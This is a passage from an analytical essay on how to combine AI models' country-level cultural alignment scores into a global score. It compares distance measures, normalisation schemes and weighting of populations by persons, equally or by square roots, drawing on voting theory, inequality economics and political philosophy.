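Averaged over the models, the ratio was 1.99 for the United States, 1.13 for Germany, 1.02 for India and 0.59 for Bangladesh. A model that always gave the global average would get a ratio of exactly 1 for every country, as long as both distances are averages over the same dimensions. The ratio was below 1 for 15 of the 20 countries, which means the global average was closer to people's answers there than the models typically were, even though the models were told which country to represent.

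The measure also affected the ranking of models. Plain distance and the deviation ratio gave the same top three but put the next six in a different order.

Newer models may adapt better to the country in the prompt, but OLMo's high 2026 score for Mongolia shows that accidental matches still occur. These matches can distort results under both the average and the minimum rule, because they benefit only models with middling answers. Such a model can outscore one that tracks differences between countries if countries near the middle have enough weight.

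The deviation ratio has its own bias. A country exactly at the global average has a ratio of 0 for any imperfect model, however close the model comes. The global average also depends on which countries are in the survey. A simpler remedy is to report each population's alignment score next to the score that the global average answers would get for that population. If a model scores 0.80 and the global average scores 0.79, the model's score is little evidence that it captures anything specific to that population.

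### Whether questions mean the same everywhere

A set of survey questions has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in different countries. Survey researchers distinguish several degrees of invariance. Configural invariance means that the same questions belong together everywhere, for example because they all reflect one attitude to authority. Metric invariance means that a given difference in that attitude changes people's answers by the same amount in each country. Scalar invariance also requires that people with the same attitude give the same answers on average, wherever they live. Comparing differences in attitudes across countries requires metric invariance, and comparing levels requires scalar invariance.

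Suppose people in two countries feel equally strongly about something, but most say "strongly agree" in the first and "agree" in the second, where custom favours milder language. A model that says "strongly agree" scores 1.00 in the first country and 0.75 in the second on a five-step scale. The model appears to represent the first country better, although opinions in the two countries are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with voting by grades. If some voters are tougher graders than others, an A from one voter may not indicate higher quality than a B from another.

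The evidence for comparability varies by survey. According to the literature review in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Alemán and Woods (2016) found that value scales from the World Values Survey lack configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. Two studies of the values questions in the European Social Survey found stronger evidence of metric invariance. Those results support comparing differences in scores within Europe, but metric invariance is not enough for the minimum rule, which requires comparable score levels.

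This complicates global scores because some of the lowest-scoring countries, such as Myanmar and Egypt in the 66-country comparison, are outside the group where the World Values Survey scales work best. Their low scores may be genuine, but before concluding that a model neglects such a country, a researcher should check which questions lower its score and ask speakers of its language how they understand them. If a few ambiguous questions account for most of the gap, it is better to drop them for every population than for one, so that all scores still cover the same topics.

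### When distance measures disagree

Scores can also lose their meaning when answers are converted into distances. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared four small open models with people in six countries, using 143 prompts based on the World Values Survey. One of its measures, the mean squared difference, compares only the average answers. It rescales these averages to run from 0 to 1, squares the gap between model and population on each question, and averages the results. Another, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the full distributions and can become very large when a model almost never gives an answer that many people choose.

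If half of a population picks the lowest answer on a scale and half picks the highest, a model that always picks the middle has a mean squared difference of 0, even though nobody chose that answer. The KL divergence would show the mismatch.

A model's distance from a country can be judged against the distances between countries. Among the six countries, Germany and Iran were the furthest apart on both measures, with a mean squared difference of 0.069 and a KL divergence of 0.44. When the model LLaMA 3 reasoned before answering and Libovický sampled its answers repeatedly, its mean squared difference from the United States was 0.059, less than that between Germany and Iran. But its KL divergence was 1.47, more than three times that between Germany and Iran.

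Across all the languages, countries and set-ups he tested, the correlation between the two measures was 0.465. It was 0.832 for Mistral's model but only 0.276 for LLaMA 3, so agreement for one model doesn't guarantee agreement for another.

Both measures treat each question separately, so they don't capture how answers to different questions are related. For example, people who want a larger role for religion may also tend to favour traditional families. Libovický therefore also compared the correlations between answers. Mistral's model had the best scores for the United States on the other two measures, but its pattern of correlations was 1.62 away from the American one, while any two of the six countries were at most 0.95 apart.

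Even closely related measures can change the winner under an average. On one question, let a model score 0.90 in one population and 0.30 in another, measured as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. A second model scores 0.60 and 0.50. With equal weighting, the first wins by 0.60 to 0.55. Using the divergence instead means squaring each distance, which changes the scores to 0.99 and 0.51 for the first model and 0.84 and 0.75 for the second. Now the second model wins by 0.795 to 0.75. The minimum rule prefers the second model either way, because squaring the distances keeps all the scores in the same order. (After averaging over many questions, this is no longer guaranteed.)

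### Dividing by the best score in each population

One possible fix is to divide each population's scores by the best score any model reached there. The best model in each population then gets 1, and the other models' scores show how close they came to it. The table shows the example's scores after this division.

| Population or method | Best original score | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
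| A | 0.80 | 1.000 | 0.813 | 0.750 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.800 | 1.000 | 0.827 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.625 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| D | 0.58 | 0.690 | 0.776 | 1.000 |
| Minimum rule | | 0.625 | **0.776** | 0.750 |
| Average, person weighting | | **0.977** | 0.830 | 0.758 |
| Average, equal weighting | | 0.779 | **0.897** | 0.835 |

The minimum rule now chooses Y instead of Z. Y's 0.45 in D is low on the original scale but is 78% of the best score there, while Z's 0.60 in A is only 75% of the best score in A. Person weighting still picks X, and equal weighting and the product still pick Y. The product's ranking cannot change, because each population's scores were only multiplied by a constant.

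Normalising scores before averaging them changes how much weight each population gets. Dividing by 0.58 in D and by 0.80 in A makes each original point in D count 1.38 times as much, relative to a point in A, as it did before. The winners stayed the same here, but if the scores had been closer, the new weights could have changed the result.

Normalising this way assumes the best score so far is as good as a model could reasonably do. That may be fair if D scores low because its survey is noisy. If D scores low because every developer neglected it, normalisation hides the neglect and gives Z full marks for a score of 0.58. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar objection to measuring each person's welfare on a scale from their own worst outcome to their own best. Such a scale would treat someone who is content with cheap food as equal to someone whom only caviar satisfies,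 which is not obviously fair.

The result also depends on which models are compared. Suppose a fourth model scores 0.90 in D and 0.30 everywhere else. It is bad for almost everyone, and its lowest normalised score is 0.375. But it raises the best score in D to 0.90, which lowers Y's normalised score there to 0.50 and Z's to 0.64, so Z wins again under the minimum rule even though neither Y nor Z has changed.

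Economists know this problem from a related method, the Kaplan normalisation, which sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1. D'Aspremont and Gevers report Arrow's objection that adding an option everyone considers worst can change the order at the top of the ranking. In the example, the method would also give the 0.15 gap between the best and worst models in B the same weight as the 0.30 gap in C.

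They add that the objection loses much of its force if there is a fixed worst outcome that does not depend on the options at hand. For alignment scores, fixed reference points could come from the survey data:

$$s'_{m,k} = \frac{s_{m,k} - b_k}{c_k - b_k}$$

Here $b_k$ is the score that the global average answers would get in population $k$, and $c_k$ is the score that a second sample of people from that population would get. A result of 0 means the model does no better than the global average, and a result of 1 means it matches the population as well as another survey would. If $b$ and $c$ were 0.55 and 0.95 in A but 0.30 and 0.70 in D, Z's score of 0.60 in A would become 0.125 and its score of 0.58 in D would become 0.70.

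Adding another model does not change these reference points, but adding another country can, because it shifts the global average. For populations close to that average, $c_k - b_k$ is small, so a little noise can change the adjusted score a lot. The adjusted score also differs from the original in that it measures how much a model has learned about a population beyond what is common to everyone. The original score of 0.58 is still the one that shows how far the model's answers are from those of people in D, because being hard to match does not make those people any better represented.

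## Weighting people, weighting cultures, or something between

Even when scores from different populations are comparable, someone has to decide how much each population counts. In the invented example, Model X wins under person weighting and Model Y wins under equal weighting. One formula covers both weightings and everything between them, so we can find the exact point where the winner changes.

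### One exponent for both weightings

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, wanted to know how well tools such as machine translation serve the world's roughly 6,500 languages. They gave each language $l$ the weight

$$w_l = \frac{n_l^{\tau}}{\sum_{j} n_j^{\tau}}$$

where $n_l$ is its number of speakers and τ is the size exponent (1 for person weighting, 0 for equal weighting). They then multiplied each weight by the quality of the technology in that language, as a share of the best possible, and added up the results. With populations in place of languages and alignment scores in place of quality, this is an ordinary weighted average.

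| τ | Weight of A | Weight of D | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.575 | **0.663** |
| 0.25 | 0.459 | 0.125 | 0.650 | **0.675** |
| 0.5 | 0.666 | 0.050 | **0.715** | 0.673 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.005 | **0.778** | 0.659 |

X overtakes Y at a τ of about 0.34, where A holds 54% of the weight, and the ranking does not switch again. When the populations are listed by size, X scores higher in A and Y scores higher in B, C and D, so the leading model changes once along the list. The ranking can switch at most that many times as τ goes from 0 to 1. With 66 countries, the leading model may change dozens of times along the list, so it is safer to plot both global scores against τ.

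The exponent also affects which populations a developer should work on first. Blasi and colleagues looked for the languages where improvement could raise the global score most. Weighting mainly by number of speakers favoured populous languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, although existing technology generally served them well. An intermediate weighting favoured languages that are both large and badly served, such as Amharic, Bengali, Yoruba and Oromo. More equal weights for each language favoured those of small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri.

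The same thing happens in the example. Bringing X up to a perfect score in one population would raise its global score by that population's weight times the shortfall, $w_k(1 - s_k)$. The gain is largest in A if τ is above 0.29, in B if τ is between 0.15 and 0.29, and in D if τ is below 0.15. This assumes the developer can close the whole gap, with the same effort in each population. If the developer is instead choosing where to gain a single point, the shortfall no longer matters, and the gain is largest in A at every τ above 0.

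Blasi and colleagues also counted languages without results as zero. The question-answering benchmarks they used covered only 17 languages, so the global number was close to zero when all languages were weighted equally. Alignment studies usually leave populations without data out of the average, so poor coverage does not lower the score.

### When the weights change the score

Let $w_k$ be the person weights, $K$ the number of populations and $\bar{s}$ the equally weighted average of a model's scores. The gap between the two averages is

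$$\sum_k w_k s_k - \bar{s} = \sum_k \left(w_k - \frac{1}{K}\right)\left(s_k - \bar{s}\right) = K \cdot \mathrm{Cov}(w, s)$$

The first step works because the terms $w_k - 1/K$ add up to zero, so subtracting $\bar{s}$ from every score doesn't change the sum. The covariance is the average of the products in the middle expression, so multiplying it by $K$ gives their sum. For X, the products for A, B, C and D are 0.146, −0.004, 0.018 and 0.043. They add up to 0.203, which is the difference between 0.778 and 0.575.

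The covariance can be broken down further:

$$K \cdot \mathrm{Cov}(w, s) = r \cdot \frac{\sigma_n}{\bar{n}} \cdot \sigma_s$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between population size and score, $\sigma_n / \bar{n}$ is the standard deviation of the population sizes divided by their mean, and $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the scores. The choice of weights makes a big difference only if sizes and scores both vary and are correlated. Y's scores vary almost as much as X's (standard deviations of 0.134 and 0.148). But the correlation with size is 0.91 for X and −0.02 for Y, so Y's two averages differ by only 0.003.

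In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models in 107 languages whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They compared the models' choices with the 40 million answers that people had given in an online experiment called the Moral Machine. Their misalignment score is a distance across six preferences, such as sparing the young over the old or more lives over fewer. It runs from 0 to about 2.45, and lower is better. To get a global score, they averaged over languages, weighting each by its number of speakers. Llama 3.1 70B had the best score, 0.55, and GPT-4o Mini had the worst, 1.45. Developers have long since replaced all of these models.

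Jin and colleagues also checked whether misalignment correlated with the number of speakers. The correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.09 across the models, and none was statistically significant, so weighting languages equally would probably have given similar global scores. For example, if the standard deviation of speaker numbers was 2.5 times their mean, a correlation of 0.09 would shift a model's global score by less than a quarter of the standard deviation of its scores across languages.

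Misalignment can vary widely between languages even when its correlation with the number of speakers is near zero. Llama 3.1 70B had a misalignment of 0.37 in Luxembourgish and 0.38 in Chinese, but 0.59 in Catalan and 0.68 in Spanish. It's unclear whether the near-zero correlation would hold for survey opinions or for current models.

Weighting by speakers also differs from weighting by people. Jin and colleagues took their numbers from a Wikipedia list of total speakers, which counts twice anyone who speaks both Hindi and English.

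### Equal weights in two recent studies

The European Social Survey supplies weights that adjust for each country's population. The Ghent study *People Are Not Just Their Countries* does not use them, so that respondents from large countries don't drive the results. It does use a second set of weights, which corrects each national sample for the kinds of people who are less likely to take part. Using only the second set is consistent, because it makes each sample resemble its country, whereas the population weights determine how much each country counts.

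Even without population weights, an average over all respondents gives more influence to countries with larger samples. Italy, which has the largest, has about 1.7 times the influence of a country with an average-sized sample. To make countries count equally, a researcher has to average within each country first.

The reason for refusing population weights suits a study of how country and social position relate to alignment, because Germany's large population does not make it more informative about that relationship. The reason would be weaker in a study of how well a model matches Europeans as a whole.

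Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, tested weights for groups within a country, but their goal was to predict how its people would answer a survey question without using any survey answers. Their method divides the country into groups by age, gender and, depending on the question, education, religion or ethnicity. A language model writes a few viewpoints for each group, and a model then predicts how someone with each viewpoint would answer. The researchers averaged the predictions within each group, then combined the groups by estimated share of the population, equally, or with extra weight for small groups.

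On GlobalOpinionQA, equal weights gave the best predictions for all four models tested. The Jensen-Shannon distance between the predictions and people's real answers was 0.267 to 0.287 with equal weights and 0.275 to 0.288 with population weights. The advantage is small, and it is less consistent on a subset of questions about health and the environment, where population weights did slightly better for two of the four models under the Wasserstein distance.

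This finding is about accuracy and has no bearing on who ought to count. The target was national opinion, in which larger groups count for more. If the predictions for every group and the population shares had been perfect, population weights would have reproduced the target exactly, and equal weights generally would not have. But the predictions had errors, which tended to be slightly larger for large groups. In low-resource countries, the third of groups with the highest weights had errors 13.8% larger than the third with the lowest. Equal weights reduced the effect of these larger errors. The population shares were also rough, because the researchers multiplied separate figures, such as the share of women and the share of Muslims, as if they were independent. Wu, Chen and colleagues caution that equal weighting is "not a universal fairness rule".

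### The case for counting persons

The main argument for person weighting is that populations matter morally only because of the people in them. Under equal weighting, each person in D counts 180 times as much as each person in A, because D has 5 million people and A has 900 million. At τ = 0.5, the ratio is still 13 to 1. If a model's score fell by 0.10 in A and rose by 0.10 in D, its equally weighted score would stay the same, which would be hard to justify to the 900 million people in A.

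On the other hand, person weighting can let one large population decide everything. Suppose a population has weight $w$ and one model leads another there by more than

$$\frac{1-w}{w}$$

Under a person-weighted average, a model that leads in one population must rank higher overall if its lead there exceeds the other populations' combined weight divided by that population's weight. This holds even if the trailing model scores 1 in all the other populations and the leading model scores 0. For A, this threshold is 0.11. X leads Y by 0.15 in A, so surveying B, C and D is a waste of money if the only purpose is to choose between these two models by this average.

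No country has this much power in a worldwide score. The threshold is below 1 only for a population with more than half of the weight, and India and China each have less than a fifth of the world's people. But a country can easily have this much power in a smaller comparison. Brazil has roughly four fifths of the world's Portuguese speakers, so it would decide a comparison across Portuguese speakers whenever two models' scores in Brazil differ by more than 0.25. Even worldwide, large countries tend to dominate in practice, because the scores of competing models are usually close together.

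Person weighting can also hide a complete failure in a small population. If X's score in D fell from 0.40 to 0, its person-weighted score would drop by only 0.002, while its equally weighted score would drop by 0.10.

A defender of person weighting can reply that D has only 0.5% of the people, so a small change in the total is correct. It still seems wrong that five million people get nothing at all, but that is an objection to averaging, which treats a drop from 0.40 to 0 exactly like a drop from 0.90 to 0.50. A rule that gives extra weight to low scores addresses this directly. Equal weighting favours small populations whether or not the model serves them badly, so it addresses the problem only by accident. Luxembourgish, for example, would have gained weight in the trolley study even though Llama 3.1 70B did better in that language than in most of the large languages.

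I think this reply succeeds against using equal weights to protect the worst-off, but there are other reasons to use them.

### The case for counting cultures

One reason to give weight to cultures, and not only to people, is that a culture may have value beyond the number of people who belong to it. On this view, a model that pushes users everywhere towards the same opinions destroys some of that value, and the loss of a culture is serious even if it has few members.

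A less ambitious argument for weighting populations equally is that it suits some research questions. A person-weighted average estimates how well a model matches the population of a randomly chosen person, while an equally weighted average estimates how well it matches a randomly chosen population. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can adapt to very different societies may reasonably prefer the second, because each society is then one test of the same ability, regardless of its size.

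Economists have argued for decades over the same choice when measuring income inequality between countries. *Globalization and Inequality* (Milanovic, 2007) distinguishes an unweighted measure, which counts each country's average income once, from a population-weighted one. A third measure uses the incomes of individuals, so it also includes inequality within countries. Milanovic compares the unweighted measure to the UN General Assembly, where each country has one ambassador. He suggests that this measure may matter if countries represent distinct cultures and cultures have intrinsic value.

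In Milanovic's data, unweighted inequality between countries rose from about 1980 to 2000 because rich countries grew faster than poor ones on average. Population-weighted inequality fell over the same period because China, which was very poor and had about a fifth of the world's people, grew extremely fast. According to his *Global Income Inequality in Numbers*, people who want to stress the unevenness of globalisation tend to prefer the unweighted measure, while those who want to stress its benefits tend to prefer the weighted one. Developers who can choose the weights after seeing the alignment scores face the same temptation to pick the measure that supports their case.

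The weighted trend depended heavily on China, without which weighted inequality was stable or even rising. With China included, it fell by 3.3 points between 1985 and 2000 on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 100. Replacing only the Chinese income figures with another historian's estimates reduced that fall to 1.9 points. Person-weighted alignment scores have the same weakness, since a flawed survey in India or China could shift the global score more than flawed surveys in dozens of small countries.

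The two trends conflict less clearly in later data. Alderson and Pandian, in *What is Really Happening with Global Inequality?*, used revised price data and found that even weighted inequality rose in the late twentieth century and fell only afterwards. Paul and Sumner (2025), using World Bank data, found that both measures fell from 1990 to about 2015 and then levelled off. Milanovic (2024), in *The three eras of global inequality, 1820–2020*, also found that the weighted measure stopped falling after 2018.

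The finding that the trend depends on a few large countries has held up better. In Paul and Sumner's data, the weighted Gini fell from about 68 to 44 points between 1990 and 2015. Without China and India, it rose from about 55 in 1990 to more than 62 in 2024. A person-weighted alignment score could likewise improve for years while most countries do not benefit, which is a good reason to report it with and without the largest populations.

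### Splitting a population

Equal weighting has a problem of its own, which is that it depends on borders. Suppose A's survey organisation starts reporting results for four provinces with 225 million people each, and opinions are identical in all four. Every model then has the same score in each province as it had in A. The equally weighted averages now have seven entries:

- X: (4 × 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.50 + 0.40) / 7 = 0.671
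- Y: (4 × 0.65 + 0.75 + 0.80 + 0.45) / 7 = 0.657

X now beats Y, although neither people's opinions nor the models' answers have changed. Values of τ between 0 and 1 reduce the problem without removing it. Splitting a population into $m$ equal parts multiplies its combined unnormalized weight by $m^{1-\tau}$. For four parts, this factor is 4 at τ = 0, 2 at τ = 0.5 and 1 at τ = 1, so square-root weights (τ = 0.5) remain sensitive to borders, whatever their merits in voting theory.

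If weights depend only on size, the only ones that no such split can affect are those proportional to size. To prove this, let $f(n)$ be the weight of a population of $n$ people before dividing by the total, and let $F$ be the combined weight of all other populations. Split the population into parts of $a$ and $b$ people with identical opinions, and take a model that scores 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Its global scores before and after the split are

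$$\frac{f(a+b)}{f(a+b)+F} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{f(a)+f(b)}{f(a)+f(b)+F}$$

Since $x/(x+F)$ increases with $x$, the two scores are equal only if $f(a+b) = f(a) + f(b)$. Splitting repeatedly until each part is a single person gives $f(n) = n \cdot f(1)$, so the weight is proportional to size. Conversely, proportional weights satisfy $f(a+b) = f(a) + f(b)$, so splitting leaves the average unchanged whatever the scores are.

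Splits like this do occur in practice. The list of languages in the trolley study contains Hebrew twice, under an old code and a new one, so Hebrew would count double in an equally weighted average. In Milanovic's historical data, the number of countries grew from about 40 to more than 150, which explains part of the long-run rise in unweighted inequality. (He finds a rise even for a fixed set of countries.)

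Supporters of equal weighting can object that four provinces with identical opinions are one culture and should count once. That seems right, but it means that the list should contain cultures rather than countries. Supporters would then need a rule for how different two populations must be to count separately, and people could dispute the borders it creates. A more modest safeguard is to fix the list before anyone has seen the scores, as with the social groups inside a country, although the list will still be somewhat arbitrary.

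### Weighting by users or by stakes

Person weighting counts people who never use AI the same as people who rely on it every day. A developer could instead weight each population by its number of users. As with person weighting, splitting a population would not change its total weight, because the users in the parts add up to the users in the whole. This holds for any weight that is a sum over individual people.

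But the number of users depends partly on how well the model works for them. Suppose everyone in the example starts out using X, and then people stop using it until the share still using it in each population equals X's score there, for example 80% in A and 40% in D. X's user-weighted score rises from 0.778 to 0.784 without any change to the model, because the people X matches worst are the most likely to have left. If each model is weighted by its own users, two models with identical scores in every population can get different global scores, so a fair comparison needs one set of user numbers for all models.

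User numbers may also reflect earlier neglect of some languages. Blasi and colleagues found that the economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of research papers on that language better than the number of speakers did. If people in poorer countries use AI less because developers have invested less in their languages, weighting by users gives developers a reason to keep underinvesting. Weighting by users also leaves out people who are affected by a model but don't use it. As *People Are Not Just Their Countries* points out, language models are built into systems such as content moderation, where users can't see their role.

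Weighting by stakes would address some of these problems. Each population's weight would be its size multiplied by how much a poor match harms each person. A poor match probably matters more where a government uses the model to advise people on family disputes than where people mostly use it to write code. But nobody has a good measure of this harm, and estimating it requires comparisons across societies that may disagree about what counts as harm.

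A developer who can't measure the stakes can still work out how much they would have to differ between populations to change the decision. X's lead over Y in A is worth 900 × 0.15 = 135, counting people in millions. Y's leads in the other populations are worth 80 × 0.15 + 15 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.05 = 16.75. If the stakes per person are the same in B, C and D, they would have to be about eight times as high as in A for Y to win. Equal weighting amounts to assuming much larger differences, with stakes per person 11 times as high in B as in A, 60 times in C and 180 times in D. The developer may be able to judge whether a factor of eight is plausible.

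## What democratic representation says about the weights

Combining countries' scores into one requires deciding how much weight each country gets. Political unions have long had to settle a similar problem when dividing votes between large and small members. Their rules range from equal votes for every member to votes nearly proportional to population. The theory behind these rules shows which of them suit an average of scores.

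### Votes for states and votes for people

*Chapter IV* of the United Nations Charter weights states equally: each member of the General Assembly has one vote, and important questions, such as recommendations on peace and security, require a two-thirds majority. The 129 least populous of the 193 members could form that majority while representing less than a tenth of the world's people. *General Assembly Reforms to Strengthen Its Effectiveness* links the rule to the uneven distribution of power when the UN was founded and to the four leading powers' wish for an organisation that would not challenge their national prerogatives. On that reading, large states could accept equal votes because the Assembly had little power over them. That reason does not apply to a global score that determines which model a billion people will use.

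The European Parliament uses degressive proportionality, which gives larger states more seats in total but fewer per person. According to IEU Monitoring, the EU treaties give every country at least 6 seats and at most 96. The table combines seat counts for 2024 to 2029 from Agence Europe's *Composition of European Parliament for 2024-2029 term ratified* with population figures from the Official Journal of the European Union (2025).

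| Country | People (millions) | Seats | People per seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 83.5 | 96 | 870,000 |
| France | 68.6 | 81 | 847,000 |
| Italy | 59.6 | 76 | 785,000 |
| Spain | 49.1 | 61 | 805,000 |
| Belgium | 11.9 | 22 | 541,000 |
| Czechia | 10.9 | 21 | 520,000 |

Malta has 6 seats for about 570,000 people, so a person there has roughly nine times as much representation as a person in Germany. Spain breaks the principle on these figures, because it has a smaller population than Italy but more people per seat. The Parliament conceded in a resolution (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) that its method of sharing out seats does not automatically comply with the principle. The European Council (2023) asked the Parliament to propose a lasting method by the end of 2026.

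If the populations in the invented example were weighted by seats, with 96 for A, 26 for B, 11 for C and 6 for D, the largest would have 16 times the weight of the smallest, instead of 180 times. Model X would still have a higher average than Model Y, 0.72 to 0.67.

The Council of the EU, where national ministers vote, counts both states and people. A law passes if at least 55% of the states (15 of 27) vote for it and those states hold at least 65% of the population, according to the Council's *Qualified majority*. The Council adopts about 80% of EU laws this way. When a proposal comes from neither the Commission nor the EU's foreign policy chief, the threshold for states rises to 72%, according to the treaty text on EUR-Lex.

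Germany, France and Italy have 46.8% of the EU's population, which would be enough to block any law if the population count alone decided. But Article 16 of the Treaty on European Union, whose text appears in Lewik's *Qualified majority for acting in the Council of the European Union*, requires a blocking minority to include at least four members. The Council's rules therefore limit the power of a few large states, while small states get no extra weight in the population count.

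### Penrose's square-root law

Square-root weights, which fall between equal and person weighting, come from a law that the British geneticist Lionel Penrose derived in 1946. According to *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers*, he proposed it for the General Assembly. The law applies to two-stage votes, in which citizens vote yes or no at home and a delegate then casts all of the country's votes for the side that won. Penrose wanted every citizen in every country to have the same chance of deciding the final result.

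Suppose a country has $n$ voters, where $n$ is odd, and each votes yes or no with equal probability, independently of the others. One voter decides the national result only if the other $n-1$ voters split evenly. The probability of an even split is

$$P(n) = \binom{n-1}{(n-1)/2}\,\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

The binomial coefficient counts the ways to split the other voters evenly, and $2^{n-1}$ is the number of ways they could vote. The approximation comes from Stirling's formula for factorials. Each voter's probability of being decisive is about 8% with 101 voters and 0.8% with 10,001, so a hundredfold increase in voters reduces it only tenfold.

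To decide the union's vote, a citizen has to tip their country, and their country has to tip the union. If $\beta_k$ is the probability that country $k$'s votes are decisive in the union, the citizen's overall chance is

$$P(n_k)\,\beta_k \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n_k}}\;\beta_k$$

This is the same in every country if $\beta_k$ is proportional to $\sqrt{n_k}$, because voting power of √N "cancels out the factor of 1/√N" (Życzkowski, Slomczyński and Zastawniak, 2006, *Physics for fairer voting*).

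A country's voting power is roughly proportional to its number of votes if there are many countries, none of them dominates and the majority threshold is well chosen. The invented example does not meet these conditions. Square-root weights give A two thirds of the votes, so under simple majority rule A decides everything and nobody in B, C or D can change the result.

An average of alignment scores has no tipping point, so equal influence means something different there. Suppose one person in population $k$ moves from one end of an answer scale to the other. This shifts the population's answer distribution by $1/n_k$, which changes a model's normalised Wasserstein score on that question by at most $1/n_k$ and its global score by at most

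$$\frac{w_k}{n_k}$$

This limit is the same everywhere only if $w_k$ is proportional to $n_k$. Penrose's own aim of equal influence for each citizen therefore leads to person weighting when the scores are averaged.

The square root could still matter if a developer first turned each population's scores into a single vote for its highest-scoring model. A would then vote for X, B and C for Y, and D for Z. Like the delegates' votes in Penrose's system, these votes show which option won in each population but not by how much.

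### When people in a country agree with one another

Penrose's voters decide independently, as if by tossing coins, but people in a country often form their opinions together. Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, worked out how this affects the best weights. They aimed to maximise the total expected utility of everyone in the union, rather than to equalise voting power. In the simplest case, each person gains 1 if the union chooses the option they prefer and loses 1 if it does not.

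If countries' opinions are independent of one another and neither option has an advantage, the best weight for a country is its expected surplus, which is the number of people who agree with its delegate's vote minus the number who disagree. A country that splits 62 to 38 has a surplus of 24% of its population.

Barberà and Jackson illustrate this with three countries of one, one and three people, all voting independently. With proportional weights, the largest country always gets its way. The expected total utility is 1.5, because its three people have an expected surplus of 1.5 and the other two are equally likely to win or lose. The best weights are 1, 1 and 1.5, which amount to one vote per country under majority rule, and they raise the total to 1.75. The large country gets less weight than its size suggests because its delegate may have the support of only two of its three people.

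To include correlated opinions, Barberà and Jackson divide each country into blocks of equal size, such as farmers or union members. Everyone in a block agrees, and different blocks decide independently. With many blocks of $p$ people each, the expected surplus of a country of $n$ people is approximately

$$w \approx p\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{n}{p}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\,p\,n}{\pi}}$$

If blocks are the same size everywhere, $p$ is constant and the weight grows with the square root of the population. If every country has the same number of blocks, $p$ grows with $n$ and the weight is proportional to population. In the invented example, A's best weight could be from about 13 to 180 times D's, depending on how opinions cluster.

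Barberà and Jackson compared these cases with two plans for the EU Council. Weights based on blocks of a million people explained 96% of the variation in the voting weights of the 2000 Nice Treaty, against 81% for weights proportional to population. The draft constitution of 2003 used proportional weights, which would be best if every country had the same number of blocks. Barberà and Jackson suspected that the real pattern lies between the two cases, because Malta probably has more than one block but fewer than Germany.

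The weights that maximise total utility can leave small countries with no say. When three countries have one, one and seven independent blocks, those weights let the largest country decide alone, and people in the other two on average gain nothing from voting.

These results have little bearing on averages of alignment scores. Barberà and Jackson's weights make up for what a yes-or-no vote leaves out, the size of each majority, and a score that compares answer distributions already includes that. If a population's score is the average of its members' scores, multiplying it by the number of people gives their exact total, and person weighting maximises that total however opinions cluster.

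Their weights are more useful for benchmarks that record only each country's most common answer. Suppose country A splits 51 to 49 on a question and country B splits 90 to 10. Matching the majority rather than the minority satisfies 18 million more people in A and 64 million more in B, so B's answer should count about 3.6 times as much, even though B has far fewer people. But the theorem assumes independence between countries. Muslims or graduates in different countries may well agree with one another, and then there may be no fixed set of weights that is best.

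### Persons or peoples

Maximising total utility assumes that individuals are the ones who count, which political philosophers dispute. Charles Beitz, in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), argued that states have no moral claims apart from those of their members. Because trade and international institutions tie people in different countries together, he wanted principles of justice that people would accept without knowing where they would be born. Thomas Pogge, in *Cosmopolitanism and Sovereignty* (1992), held that individual human beings are the ultimate units of moral concern, that they all have this status equally, and that everyone, including foreigners, has to respect it. The main argument for person weighting rests on this view.

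Beitz and Pogge extended John Rawls's theory of justice from one society to the world, but Rawls did not extend it in this way. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he imagines representatives of whole peoples who choose principles for relations between them without knowing how large their own people is. They agree that their peoples will treat one another as equals, including "decent" peoples, which are not liberal but respect basic human rights and consult their members. Rawls feared that principles based on the equality of individuals would deny such peoples the toleration they are due.

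Rawls also wanted peoples to bear the consequences of their own choices. In one example, two societies start equally rich. One industrialises, while the other prefers a slower life and ends up half as wealthy, and he thinks it would be wrong to tax the first to compensate the second. A cosmopolitan can reply that a child born in the poorer society never made that choice. The same reply applies to alignment scores when a government or a majority speaks for a whole country. In the version of the example where A has a minority of 90 million people with a score of 0.35, giving A equal standing does not help them.

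Will Kymlicka takes a position between the two in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). He starts from individuals but argues that people need a secure culture to make meaningful choices, and that members of minority cultures can lose that security through no fault of their own. He therefore defends "external protections", which shield a group from the larger society's decisions, but generally rejects "internal restrictions", which let a group limit its own members' freedom. Jeremy Waldron objected in 1992 that people can draw on many cultures at once and do not need one of their own. Kymlicka answers that most people are deeply attached to the culture they grew up in.

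The dispute does not translate directly into a choice between person weighting and equal weighting. A cosmopolitan can count every individual equally and still give extra weight to badly served people, as Beitz and Pogge did when they applied Rawls's difference principle worldwide. Rawls expected larger peoples to contribute more to joint organisations and to receive more in return, so equal standing does not require equal shares. Kymlicka's argument supports protecting a small culture from particular harms, and giving that culture a larger weight in an average may not protect it.

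### Weights, vetoes and the double test

Suppose a developer uses Model Z and is considering replacing it with Model Y. The EU Council's approach suggests switching only if Y improves both the person-weighted average and the equally weighted average.

| | Model Z | Model Y | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, person weighting | 0.602 | 0.659 | +0.058 |
| Average, equal weighting | 0.603 | 0.663 | +0.060 |
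| Score in D | 0.58 | 0.45 | −0.13 |

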